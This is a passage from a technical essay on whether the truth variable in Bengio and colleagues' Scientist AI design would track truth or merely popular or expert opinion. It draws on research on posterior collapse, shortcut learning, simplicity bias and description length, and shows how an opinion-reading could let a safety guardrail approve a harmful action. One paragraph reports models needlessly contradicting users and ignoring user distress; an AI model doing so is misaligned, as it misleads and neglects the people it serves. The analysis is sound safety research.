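Posterior collapse corresponds to disuse only. In copying and consensus substitution, the truth variable still depends on the text but has the wrong meaning. Researchers usually detect collapse by checking whether the inference network's output stays close to the prior. Lucas and colleagues, for example, count a latent variable as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior is below a small threshold for nearly all the data. Another common measure is the mutual information between the latent variable and the data. For one source in the running example, the averages in bits are:

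| | KL from the prior | Mutual information with the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Copying | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Consensus substitution | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Disuse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Copying and consensus substitution both score better on the KL measure than the right answer does. Consensus substitution would have suspiciously low mutual information here, but only someone who knew that the right value was 0.10 would notice. If the variable meant "most people would say x", neither measure would reveal it, because that statement can have the same probability as x itself.

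The KL term can rise even when the model barely uses its latent variable. He et al. found that during annealing the KL term rose while the mutual information stayed small, so the network's output had moved away from the prior but contained little information about the text.

*Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) examined what measures of collapse detect in 180 trained models. Two measures, one based on entropy and one on variance, agreed on more than 99% of latent dimensions. Both measure how much a dimension varies, but not what the variation represents. After correcting for scale, the researchers could still read properties of the data, including its class label, from dimensions that both measures classed as collapsed. These measures could therefore class a truth variable as collapsed when it still contains information, or as active when it contains the wrong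 information.

### Whether the remedies suit a truth variable

Annealing starts with no penalty for storing information in the latent variable, which rewards copying. With one source, the best way to reconstruct the text is to set the truth variable equal to the assertion. With two sources, the best yes-or-no variable records what one of them said, as if that source were infallible. Once the penalty returns, disagreement with further sources should count against this solution, but the model would first have to unlearn it. Annealing also doesn't reliably stop the model from ignoring the latent variable. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that annealing normally also needs word dropout or early stopping, and in He and colleagues' experiments an ordinary VAE with annealing still collapsed on both text datasets.

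The free-bits method penalizes only information above a threshold. The right posterior in the running example needs 0.10 bits on average, but nobody would know this figure in advance for a real claim. A threshold slightly above one bit would remove the penalty for copying if the prior could move to 0.52.

Fleuret tested increasing thresholds using training texts made of rows of underscores, each with a block of eight identical letters at a random position and a few random exclamation marks. With a very low threshold, the model did not use the latent variable. As the threshold rose, the variable stored the position of the block, then also the exclamation marks, and finally the whole sequence, at which point the model generated incorrect texts.

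A truth variable should sometimes stay at the prior, for example when the text is fiction. A threshold of 0.10 bits would let an estimate drift from 0.30 to about 0.48 without penalty. Delta-VAEs, which Lucas and colleagues describe, go further by making it impossible for the posterior to equal the prior, which would be wrong for uninformative text.

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) uses a prior that depends on the context instead of free bits, so the prior can move toward the posteriors. This could help with a truth variable if the context contained evidence about x, but if the context were mostly opinion, the prior would reflect that opinion.

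Weakening the decoder is the most promising of these remedies, because it can make the truth variable the only connection between sources, as in Dawid–Skene. Hiding all the preceding words would hurt performance too much, as Bowman's results show. Chen and colleagues instead propose letting the decoder see only the details that the latent variable should not store. In their image models, a decoder that sees only nearby pixels models texture itself and leaves overall shape to the latent variable. For testimony, the decoder could see the source, the venue and the style of the text, but not what anyone else said about x. The latent variable would then have to carry whatever the sources have in common, though this could be the content of the textbooks instead of the truth.

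Skip connections give the latent variable a more direct route into the decoder, which makes it easier to use but no more useful when the decoder already has the same information. Bowman and colleagues tried something similar by supplying the latent variable at every word and saw little difference.

Wang and colleagues designed a decoder that can never give the same predictions for two different values of the latent variable. On the Yahoo texts, 80% of its latent dimensions were active, compared with none in an ordinary VAE, and it fit the data about equally well. If the latent variable is whether a claim is true or false, the design guarantees only that sources assert true and false claims at different rates. A model with the two labels swapped also meets this condition, as does one in which the variable means "x is in the textbooks". Wang and colleagues also note that the guarantee does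 not cover cases where the inference network collapses but the exact posterior does not.

*Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) replaces such constraints on the decoder with an added loss for reconstructing the latent variable. This could be harmful when the latent variable represents truth. The truth is easiest to recover from what people say if they assert every true claim and no false ones, so the loss would favour a world model in which copying people's assertions gives the truth.

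Finally, a design can require the model to include the latent variable in its predictions, as Scientist AI's Requirement 4.6 does. But Bengio and colleagues' Predictor could still make the same prediction whether x is true or false. If its context included another source's assertion, it could get the 0.013 bits from that assertion instead.

*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) describes a stronger incentive to use the latent variable. The information in the variable adds to the model's loss whether or not the decoder uses it, so ignoring it is wasteful. In the running example, knowing the truth would save 0.103 bits per assertion, about eight times as much as knowing what one other source said. But a variable that recorded the assertion itself would save 0.999 bits, so this incentive would favour copying unless that variable also added more to the loss.

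## Shortcut learning and the preference for simple solutions

Posterior collapse explains only disuse. Research on shortcut learning offers an explanation for copying and consensus substitution, because it deals with networks that get the right answers for the wrong reasons.

### What counts as a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differs systematically from it. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the positions changed. It had learned to tell the objects apart by position, and nothing in the training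 pictures showed that it should use shape instead.

Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut still works on new examples from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test set can't reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using how common it was there.

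For a truth variable, the correlation in the training data would be between what people say and what is true. This correlation does not hold when a claim is a popular misconception or a lie.

### What "simple" can mean

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) describe its extreme form, in which networks learn only the simplest features that solve a task, even when more robust but more complex ones are available. They point out that the field has no general definition of a "feature", which is why the standard demonstrations use partly artificial data.

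A function can be called simple because of its shape (for example, its decision boundary needs few straight pieces), because a network learns it quickly, or because it takes few bits to write down. These measures often agree, but not always. The rule "the number of ones in this string of 50 bits is odd" takes one line to write, yet its decision boundary needs a very large number of straight pieces, and networks can hardly learn it with ordinary training.

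### Experiments with easy and hard features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues used the first measure in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They gave networks points with 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict a point's class perfectly. A single cut separated the two classes on the first coordinate, but each of the others needed four cuts because the classes alternated in five bands.

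To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a coordinate's values among the test points, which breaks its link with the class. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex ones at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. With the simple coordinate removed from the data, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

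In one set of images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was 98% or more, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. A network that had learned "people say x" might likewise memorise the corrections of famous misconceptions, which are common on the web, and remain wrong about the rest.

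Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how reliable an easy feature has to be before a network prefers it to a harder one. Their inputs were 32-bit strings. The first half contained a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the second half contained one that requires an exclusive-or, which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% to 100% of the time, and the network already preferred it at 80%.

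They also trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks preferred colour to shape and shape to texture, which matched how easily a linear classifier could read each feature from the untrained networks. Training sometimes made the neglected feature harder to read. A network that learned to rely on general opinion rather than truth might therefore also lose some of its ability to represent the truth.

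*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how predictive a feature was separately from how available it was to the network, and confirmed that networks can favor a more available feature over a more predictive one. In the paper's theoretical analysis, this bias appears in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer but not in linear ones.

### Shortcuts in large language models

Those networks were small, and some of the tasks were artificial, but shortcuts also occur in large models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" The model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It could evidently do the sum, but something about the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. The researchers traced many such failures in an open model to accidental patterns in its public training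 data.

They also built a program that searches for prompts that set off a given habit. Of the 75 prompts it ended up with for each model, 52% produced an unjustified contradiction from Haiku 4.5, 39% from Sonnet 4.5 and 9% from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's models in ascending order of capability. For the habit of focusing on a task and ignoring the user's distress, the shares were 12%, 91% and 39%, so the more capable models were not consistently better. These figures measure how easily a search finds failures, and the rates in ordinary use would be far lower.

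Some shortcuts depend on the form of a sentence. According to *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), language models associate sentence patterns with subject areas and do worse when a familiar pattern appears in another area, though the study did not include reasoning models. Scientist AI's factual syntax is also a sentence pattern, and it would occur mostly in fields with good measurements. If nearly every training record in factual syntax were true, a network could do well on those records by giving any sentence in that form a probability near one. Training on false statements in the same form, labeled as false, would remove that shortcut.

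Other shortcuts depend on recognising a familiar problem. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated groups of models did well on a classic card puzzle. On a puzzle that looked different but had the same logic, models that reasoned step by step still agreed with one another almost completely, mostly on wrong answers.

Larger models seem to depend less on surface form. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained models on "impossible languages", made for example by shuffling the words of ordinary sentences. Larger models learned these languages better and relied less on sentence structure and more on meaning. But *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that false associations in training text produce confident, consistent errors that persist in larger models. More data doesn't solve the problem, since Geirhos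 and colleagues observe that even very large datasets contain systematic biases.

Scale should therefore help more against copying than against consensus substitution, because copying depends on matching a query to a sentence in the text. Recognizing general opinion requires understanding what text means, so a model that understands text better will also know better what people think.

Training against shortcuts helps somewhat. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images and found that even the best often relied on misleading cues. Fine-tuning on artificial examples made models more robust to unfamiliar kinds of cue but lowered their overall performance.

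### The argument that collapse is a shortcut

The case for expecting a network to confuse assertion with truth has four premises:

1. An assertion is visible on the surface of the text.
2. Assertions agree with the truth on most claims.
3. Inferring the truth requires weighing sources.
4. Training favours the easier feature.

The first premise is plainly true of a single assertion, since a communication act includes who said what. But no single record contains general opinion. A network has to accumulate it over many documents, which it does by learning to predict text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct solutions and solutions from a consistent false rule. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90%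 of pairs when 80% did.

A newly initialised network therefore has easy access to assertions but not to opinion, unlike one that starts from an existing language model.

The second premise fails in the running example. The source's assertion matches the truth on 24% + 42% = 66% of claims, while a network that called every claim false would be right on 70%. But the majority view among many such sources would always be right if the sources were independent, and on the real websites that Li and colleagues studied, the most common value was usually right. A network is therefore more likely to learn general opinion as a shortcut than any one source's assertion.

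Developers can also weaken the correlation in the data they control. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) did this for logic problems by balancing the examples so that superficial features, such as token count, no longer predicted whether a statement was provable. According to the paper, a network may still exploit subtler features. The equivalent for testimony would be to include many verified facts that people tend to deny and many refuted claims that people tend to assert.

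How hard it is to weigh sources depends on how they are related. If they are independent and their habits are known, weighing them takes only addition. In the running example, the log-odds that x is true start at −1.22 bits. Each source that asserts x adds 1 bit, and each source that doesn't subtracts 1.58. This sum is a linear function, as simple as a majority vote by the measure Shah and colleagues used.

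The function is more complex when sources copy each other. A copied assertion should get no weight, so the weight of one input depends on another, which a fixed set of weights can't express.

Existing models seem to have learned the easier task of ranking sources by credibility, but not to discount repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals. Repeating the statement from the less credible source reversed these preferences. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences, so this failure is at least partly correctable.

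The experiments above support the fourth premise as a tendency, but there are exceptions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a case in which a network trained on bird photographs learned the shortcut more slowly than the correct feature. Also, in most of these experiments the researchers gave the network correct labels for all or nearly all training examples, whereas Scientist AI would have labels only for verified facts.

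For every other claim, the model is trained by predicting what people said. General opinion is very nearly the label for that task, whereas the background in the bird photographs only correlates with the label. The lack of truth labels therefore strengthens the case that the model learns a shortcut.

### Why a fact may be simpler than many opinions

The best reply is that a preference for simple solutions may favor the truth. Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact, such as whether a compound has a certain property, can explain what people say about the compound in many contexts, whereas a model without the fact has to account for each context separately. A variable that meant something other than the fact would also need a longer description, because it would have to fit paraphrases, measurements and deductions as well as opinions.

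This reply measures simplicity by the description length of the whole body of text, while the shortcut argument is about the function that answers a single query and how soon a network learns it. A function that reports what is asserted can be the simplest and the first one learned, even if the shortest description of all the text contains a separate truth variable.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show how the two arguments fit together. They model a network as choosing the solution with the smallest total

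(bits to describe the model) + N × (excess bits per example),

where N is the number of training examples. The first term counts once, while the second grows with the data. A crude, cheap rule therefore wins when data are scarce, and a more accurate but longer one wins once

N > (extra bits to describe it) / (bits it saves per example).

One experiment tested when networks switch from one feature to another, using images of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether the digit was small or large, and colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the shape of the digit. Across all the experiments on switching, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

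Marty and colleagues estimate a model's description length from the excess loss the network accumulates before it has learned the task. By this measure, a model that a network learns quickly has a short description, which links the second and third meanings of "simple". But a short description of the data as a whole can still include a component that takes a long time to learn.

Suppose a truth variable takes 1,000 extra bits to describe. In the running example, it saves up to 0.103 bits per assertion compared with a model that treats all assertions as unrelated. At that rate, it offsets the extra 1,000 bits after about 9,700 assertions, which is a tiny amount of text.

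A truth variable saves no bits over a variable for general opinion on most records, because both explain why people agree. It helps only where truth and opinion differ, as when a measurement contradicts what everyone says. If one record in 100,000 is of this kind and saves one bit, the truth variable needs 100 million records to offset the 1,000 bits it adds to the model's description. Without such records, it never offsets them. The description-length argument is therefore strong against copying, but its strength against consensus substitution depends on how many records show that opinion is wrong.

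More data can also lead a network to a different shortcut. In a second set of experiments, Marty and colleagues added watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but only in the training environments. Using the watermarks required memorising many patterns, and with enough images, networks learned them and stopped relying on the digit's shape. The equivalent for text would be detailed knowledge of what each community believes, which predicts assertions better than the truth does.

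Real networks don't always find the shortest description. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks kept relying on a feature that predicted the answer 95% of the time, even though they had enough examples to learn a perfect feature if it had been the only one available. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier claim that models favour correct answers more strongly when the competing false rule takes longer to describe.

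### Where the errors should fall

A network that substitutes general opinion for truth will be right wherever opinion is right. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and general opinion is wrong on 20 of them. This network gets 980 right. A network that tracks truth, and has enough evidence to reject half of the misconceptions, gets 990. Slightly better knowledge of geography could also produce the difference between 98% and 99%. On the 20 misconceptions, however, the first network gets none right and the second gets 10.

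The network with consensus substitution can even get the higher average score. If the people who wrote the answer key shared the 20 misconceptions, that network would score 100% and the sound system 99%.

Krestnikov's experiments are the closest to a controlled test of this prediction. He measured the probability a model gave the correct answer as a share of the total it gave all the answers his generator could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, so it favoured the truth somewhat. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 49.3% on answers of equal length. Models with 3.08 billion weights scored 56.6% and 49.3% respectively.

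The exception was one kind of false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation. It left the correct answer with 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. His models also had no truth variable, and a text predictor should reproduce the frequencies. The results show that learning to predict text does little to make a network favor the truth when people are wrong in a consistent way.

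Errors also cluster in large models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared the answers of four models from different families. They were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. According to the paper, four of the six were genuine errors, each traceable to a shared convention or rule of thumb. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. This error reflects a shared habit more than a false belief, so it supports the prediction only loosely.

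A model's confidence is unlikely to reveal these errors. Shah and colleagues found that a network relying on a simple feature stays confident even when several complex features contradict it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* found that standard detectors missed errors caused by false associations, including detectors that check whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly.

Testing on unfamiliar data doesn't always reveal shortcuts either. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared question-answering models and found that some of these tests ranked the models in an order unrelated to their reliance on shortcuts. Those tests were a worse guide to shortcut reliance than ordinary tests on familiar data. A useful test for a truth variable has to use data in which the usual correlation between opinion and truth doesn't hold.

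It also has to allow for honest errors, such as the one about ulcers. The informative questions are those that most people get wrong even though the training data contain enough evidence to show the error. They should also be too obscure for the network to have memorised a correction. On those questions, a sound system's answers should move away from general opinion as the evidence accumulates, while the answers of a network with consensus substitution should change only when people change their minds.

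## The argument that facts explain text better than opinions do

So far, the case that Scientist AI's truth variable would keep its meaning rests on argument rather than experiment. Bengio and colleagues state it as two assumptions. Assumption 4.10, "factual latent dominance", is that latent factual variables, meaning properties of the world other than communication acts, will typically play a central explanatory role in the causal models that best fit a large data set. Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computation, the trained Predictor has "semantic coverage", meaning that it does not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data disprove that reading.

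An idea called semantic anchoring is supposed to support both assumptions. On this account, a network learns what a latent statement means from everything the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, deductions, measurements and what people said in different places and periods. The argument relies on four claims: facts cause what people say, one fact explains many texts, facts constrain one another while assertions can conflict, and the same words name both a fact and the content of a claim about it. General opinion is the rival explanation in each case.

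### Opinion lies between the fact and the text

States of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which in turn cause what they say. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a causal model that includes the facts will predict assertions better than one that treats assertions as having no deeper cause. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientists likewise explain the world through its actual properties and don't build theories out of sentences like "somebody said this causes this".

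This is a good argument against a model that represents assertions but nothing that explains them. But beliefs are also properties of the world. "Most doctors believe that stress causes ulcers" is in factual syntax and describes a cause of what doctors write. Bengio himself listed what a person actually thinks among the latent variables that connect facts to text. Assumption 4.10 could therefore hold in a model that explains text entirely by beliefs and in which "x is true" has no particular meaning.

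Opinion also affects text more directly than facts do. In the first textbook model, 25% of claims are true, the textbooks contain 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and people assert 80% of the claims in the textbooks and 40% of the rest. Knowing whether the textbooks contain a claim reduces the uncertainty about whether a person asserts it by 0.103 bits, compared with 0.058 bits for knowing whether the claim is true. If we already know what the textbooks contain, knowing whether the claim is true doesn't reduce the uncertainty any further.

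The argument works better for things people see for themselves. Someone who reports rain in Montreal has usually seen it, and there is no general opinion about the rain for them to repeat.

### One fact or one worldview

A fact can explain what people say about it across many languages and centuries. But a community's worldview can also explain many texts, and it covers many claims at once. A model can use forum members' belief that the Earth is flat to predict what they will say about eclipses, Antarctica and photographs from space.

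Facts explain text better than opinions do when communities formed their opinions separately. Suppose two countries write their textbooks without any contact, and each includes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The textbooks will agree on 82% of claims, compared with 58% if their contents were unrelated. A variable for whether each claim is true explains the extra agreement and saves 0.23 bits per claim, even if nobody has measured anything.

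With only two countries, a model in which one copied the other fits as well as a model with a common cause. Agreement among three or more would favour a common cause, but that cause need not be the truth of the claim. The Sun appears to circle the Earth when seen from any country, so astronomers who had never heard of each other could easily have agreed that it does.

### A description-length comparison

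We can compare these explanations by adding the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data with its help. Take three models:

- Truth only: whether x is true determines the result of any measurement and affects each source directly.
- Opinion only: whether general opinion accepts x affects each source, and measurements agree with opinion at some fixed rate.
- Truth and opinion: truth determines measurements and influences opinion, and opinion influences what each source says.

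Suppose the data come from the textbook model above, with general opinion in place of the textbooks. For each claim, we see which of 100 sources assert it, and for some claims we also have conclusive measurements. The table shows how many more bits per claim each model needs than the best model, not counting the bits needed to describe the model itself.

| Evidence about the claim | Truth only | Opinion only | Truth and opinion |
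|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sources | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 sources, one measurement | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 sources, two measurements | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The truth-only model does badly because it treats sources' mistakes as independent. It predicts that 76% of sources will assert a true claim and 44% a false one. When general opinion is wrong, which happens for one claim in ten, the actual shares are 40% and 80%, and the model needs about 37 extra bits for each such claim. Myths, ideologies and copied errors would all have this effect.

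On claims that nobody has measured, the truth-only model can remove its disadvantage by letting its variable track opinion instead of truth. If most of the data are testimony, a model with room for only one variable will therefore fit best when that variable represents opinion, even if it is labeled "x is true".

If each claim is measured only once, the opinion-only model can learn that measurements confirm 75% of the claims people accept and 3.6% of those they reject. These frequencies are correct, so adding a truth variable would not improve the predictions, even for measurements that contradict everyone.

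A second measurement makes the difference. If the first one shows that a widely accepted claim is false, the opinion-only model still gives a 75% probability that the second will show it to be true. With H(p) for the average number of bits needed to record a yes-or-no result that has probability p, the second measurement costs this model

0.30 × H(0.75) + 0.70 × H(0.036) = 0.30 × 0.81 + 0.70 × 0.22 ≈ 0.40 bits.

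The model with both variables needs no bits for the second measurement, because it can already predict the result. The earlier estimate that a truth variable saves one bit whenever a measurement contradicts opinion was therefore too high. The variable saves bits only if some other record depends on the same fact.

If the truth variable again adds 1,000 bits to the model's description, about 2,500 claims with two measurements each would offset the addition. Science provides far more such claims, but testimony alone would never offset it.

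Once a model has both variables, the truth variable helps it predict further measurements and changes of opinion. Suppose that textbooks drop 20% of their false claims and 1% of their true ones every decade. Given only that a claim is in the textbooks, a model would assign it about a 6% chance of being dropped. If the model could also infer from measurements that the claim is false, it would assign a 20% chance. For ulcers, a truth variable would have helped predict that medical opinion was about to change.

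Having both variables also limits how far repetition can shift the model's estimate. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of LawZero's design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. They expect ordinary training on this text to produce a model that repeats the claim. With contextualized data, they argue, each repetition would only give the model more information about the people who say the Earth is flat, "without necessarily affecting" its estimate of whether that is true.

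In the example above, a flood of assertions could still raise the probability of x, because opinion is usually right, but only from 0.25 to 0.75. A conclusive measurement would override the assertions. If the model could tell that the flood came from one group, the probability would rise less or not at all. In the opinion-only model, the variable called "x is true" would rise to nearly 1.

### Subjects without measurements

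If truth and opinion were related in the same way everywhere, a truth variable that helped a model explain measurements in physics would be justified in politics as well, and the model would need an extra rule to drop it outside the sciences.

General opinion is more reliable on some subjects than on others, so a model might need three new numbers for politics: how many claims are true, how often opinion accepts true claims, and how often it accepts false ones. At 10 bits each, these numbers would add 30 bits to the model, and without political measurements they would never save that many bits in describing the data. The shortest model might then have a truth variable for physics and only an opinion variable for politics. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past event, but they have no similar requirement for different subjects.

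### Whether the data show what causes what

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about LawZero's earlier proposal, objects that no amount of data can reveal the correct causal model unless the system acts on the world or starts with causal assumptions. The example supports this, because a model in which opinion causes truth would fit every row of the table as well as one in which truth causes opinion.

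A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. The essay's author answered that the order of events would not settle much. Bengio and colleagues do use it to exclude models that date a cause later than its effect. This rule is enough in the case of ulcers, because the bacteria were infecting stomachs long before anyone wrote a textbook about them.

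The direction of the arrow matters less to the meaning of the truth variable than the objection implies, because the model has a separate variable that explains why measurements agree whichever way the arrow points. An error about the direction would matter more for predicting the effects of an intervention, such as rewriting the textbooks.

### Facts constrain one another

Facts have to be consistent with each other, but people's assertions can conflict even when the records of what they said are all true. Bengio and colleagues argue that this favours factual variables, because settling one affects predictions throughout the data.

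These connections could provide the second measurement that the truth variable needs. If bacteria cause most ulcers, doctors should find them in biopsies and antibiotics should cure the disease. Both observations depend on the same fact, although neither repeats the other.

However, opinions constrain one another too. Someone's view on one political question often predicts their views on several others, and a religion or an ideology can be more consistent than an unfinished science. Contradictions are common between communities but much rarer within one. Consistency is therefore evidence against a variable that mixes everyone's opinions, but not against one that follows a single dominant group. It helps distinguish truth from a coherent opinion only when the chain of reasoning reaches something somebody has observed.

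### The same words for the fact and the claim

"The Sun revolves around the Earth" appears word for word inside "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." Bengio and colleagues argue that the most efficient way to compress the data is therefore to learn one representation of the shared words and use it in both sentences. Giving the words a different hidden meaning in each sentence would lengthen the description, which is justified only if predictions improve enough to offset the added length. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly say that the reuse of words in many contexts anchors the variables' meanings.

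This argument is convincing when the change of meaning is arbitrary. If "compound C is toxic" came to mean that C is expensive, the network would need a special exception for one use of "toxic", and its predictions about poisonings would get worse. But "people accept that compound C is toxic" uses every word in its normal sense. One short rule, to read every x as "people accept x", covers the whole language and might add a few dozen bits to the description of the entire model, however many claims there are. The network can learn from the shared words which claim the variable is about, but not whether the variable stands for the claim's truth or its acceptance.

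Bengio and colleagues could reply that people already use "most people believe x" to express opinion, so a network that gave "x is true" the same meaning would have no phrase left for truth. People also write things like "Most people believe x, but it is false." If "false" meant that people reject x, this sentence would contradict itself, and a network that interpreted it that way would predict the following text poorly.

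This is a good reason to expect a network to distinguish truth from popular opinion. The network could still confuse truth with expert opinion, because "Most people believe x, but experts reject it" also makes sense. It could use factual syntax for what well-informed people would say and still understand nearly all such text. Such a network would have given the wrong answer about ulcers for as long as the experts did, even if it had evidence that they were wrong.

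Current language models sometimes confuse whether someone holds a belief with whether the belief is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) cites earlier results from KaBLE, a benchmark of questions about facts and beliefs, in which models often failed to acknowledge that a user held a belief when the belief was false. The new study tests 18 verbs for expressing a belief, along with instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. It finds little evidence in earlier work that models separate confirming what a user believes from judging whether it is true.

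In these failures, the truth of a claim affects the answer to a question about belief, which is the reverse of consensus substitution. The models also weren't trained on contextualized data. Even so, the failures are evidence that a network given the words "I believe" can still answer as if they were not there.

### Premises that still need tests

Bengio and colleagues call both assumptions "empirical adequacy premises" and say that anyone who builds the system should test them where possible. They support Assumption 4.11 by pointing to the language skills of existing models, which they expect a good Predictor to match. They concede that these skills do not guarantee that a latent variable written in factual syntax refers to what it should.

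Bengio suggested comparing the system's reading of the words with an ordinary language model's reading of them. This should work well for detecting a variable whose meaning has become strange. It would be less reliable for detecting consensus substitution, especially if the test compared the two systems' answers, because ordinary models share many common errors.

Where the anchoring is weak, the Predictor should again express uncertainty or abstain. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, said he could imagine the method either generalizing well from the hard sciences to psychology or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. He would prefer that to the excessive confidence of current models, particularly on questions of safety.

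Whether this makes a guardrail safe depends on how much weight the Predictor gives each reading. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of causing harm, but people wrongly consider it safe, so the opinion reading puts the chance at only 1%. If the Predictor weights the two readings equally, its estimate is 15.5%, and a guardrail that blocks anything above 5% will stop the action. If it gives the opinion reading 90% of the weight, its estimate is 3.9%, and the guardrail will allow the action.

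The prior favours short descriptions, so the weights are likely to be unequal. In the usual version, every extra bit halves a model's prior probability. If two readings fit the data equally well but one takes ten more bits to describe, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight. Ten bits is roughly enough to encode a word or two of English.

The Predictor could therefore assign a probability close to 1 to the shorter reading without any evidence for it. If the shorter reading were the opinion one, the guardrail would receive no warning. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the length of either reading.

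## Experiments on whether networks trained on text learn a truth variable

Nobody has yet trained a Predictor on contextualized data, so the weight it would give to the opinion reading is unknown. The nearest evidence is that probes can separate true statements from false ones using the internal activations of many ordinary language models, even though their designers gave them no truth variable.

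### A world of four-token texts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a very simple world in which a text predictor benefits from tracking truth. Every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. One example is

capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British.

Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from the full list of attributes, so errors tend to occur together. If a text begins "capital of France, Rome", for example, Churchill's nationality in that text is also random.

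Suppose a network has memorised the right attributes and has to predict the fourth token. If it knows that the text is true, the prediction costs 0 bits. If it knows that the text is false, it has to guess among all N attributes, which costs log₂ N bits. A network that ignores the difference gives the right attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest over the others. This costs an extra −log₂ ρ bits on true texts and an extra −log₂(1 − ρ) bits on false ones. When N is large, the average saving from knowing whether the text is true is therefore the binary entropy of ρ:

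H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are true, 0.08 bits if 99% are true and 0.011 bits if 99.9% are true. In the running example, one source's assertion saves 0.013 bits in predicting another's, which is close to the last figure.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind current language models, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the texts true. It learned in two phases. Within 1,000 training steps, it had memorised the attributes and gave the right one a probability near 1 even in false texts. A linear classifier could tell from the network's internal activity whether a text was true only after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network began to give the right attribute a lower probability after a wrong one. The second phase came later when 99.9% of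 the texts were true, and did not occur when all of them were.

Training can therefore produce a truth variable even when the variable improves predictions by only about a hundredth of a bit, at least in a world with little else to learn. This is encouraging, because a truth variable only slightly improves a network's predictions of what people say.

The network adds the vector for the subject to the vector for the attribute that follows it. If the attribute is correct for that subject, the two vectors nearly cancel, so their sum is short. A normalization step then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what remains of a short vector, including the prediction for the fourth token. If the attribute is wrong, less cancels and the prediction stays spread out. The network detects truth by comparing the attribute with the one it has memorized for that subject.

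### "True" as the most frequent answer

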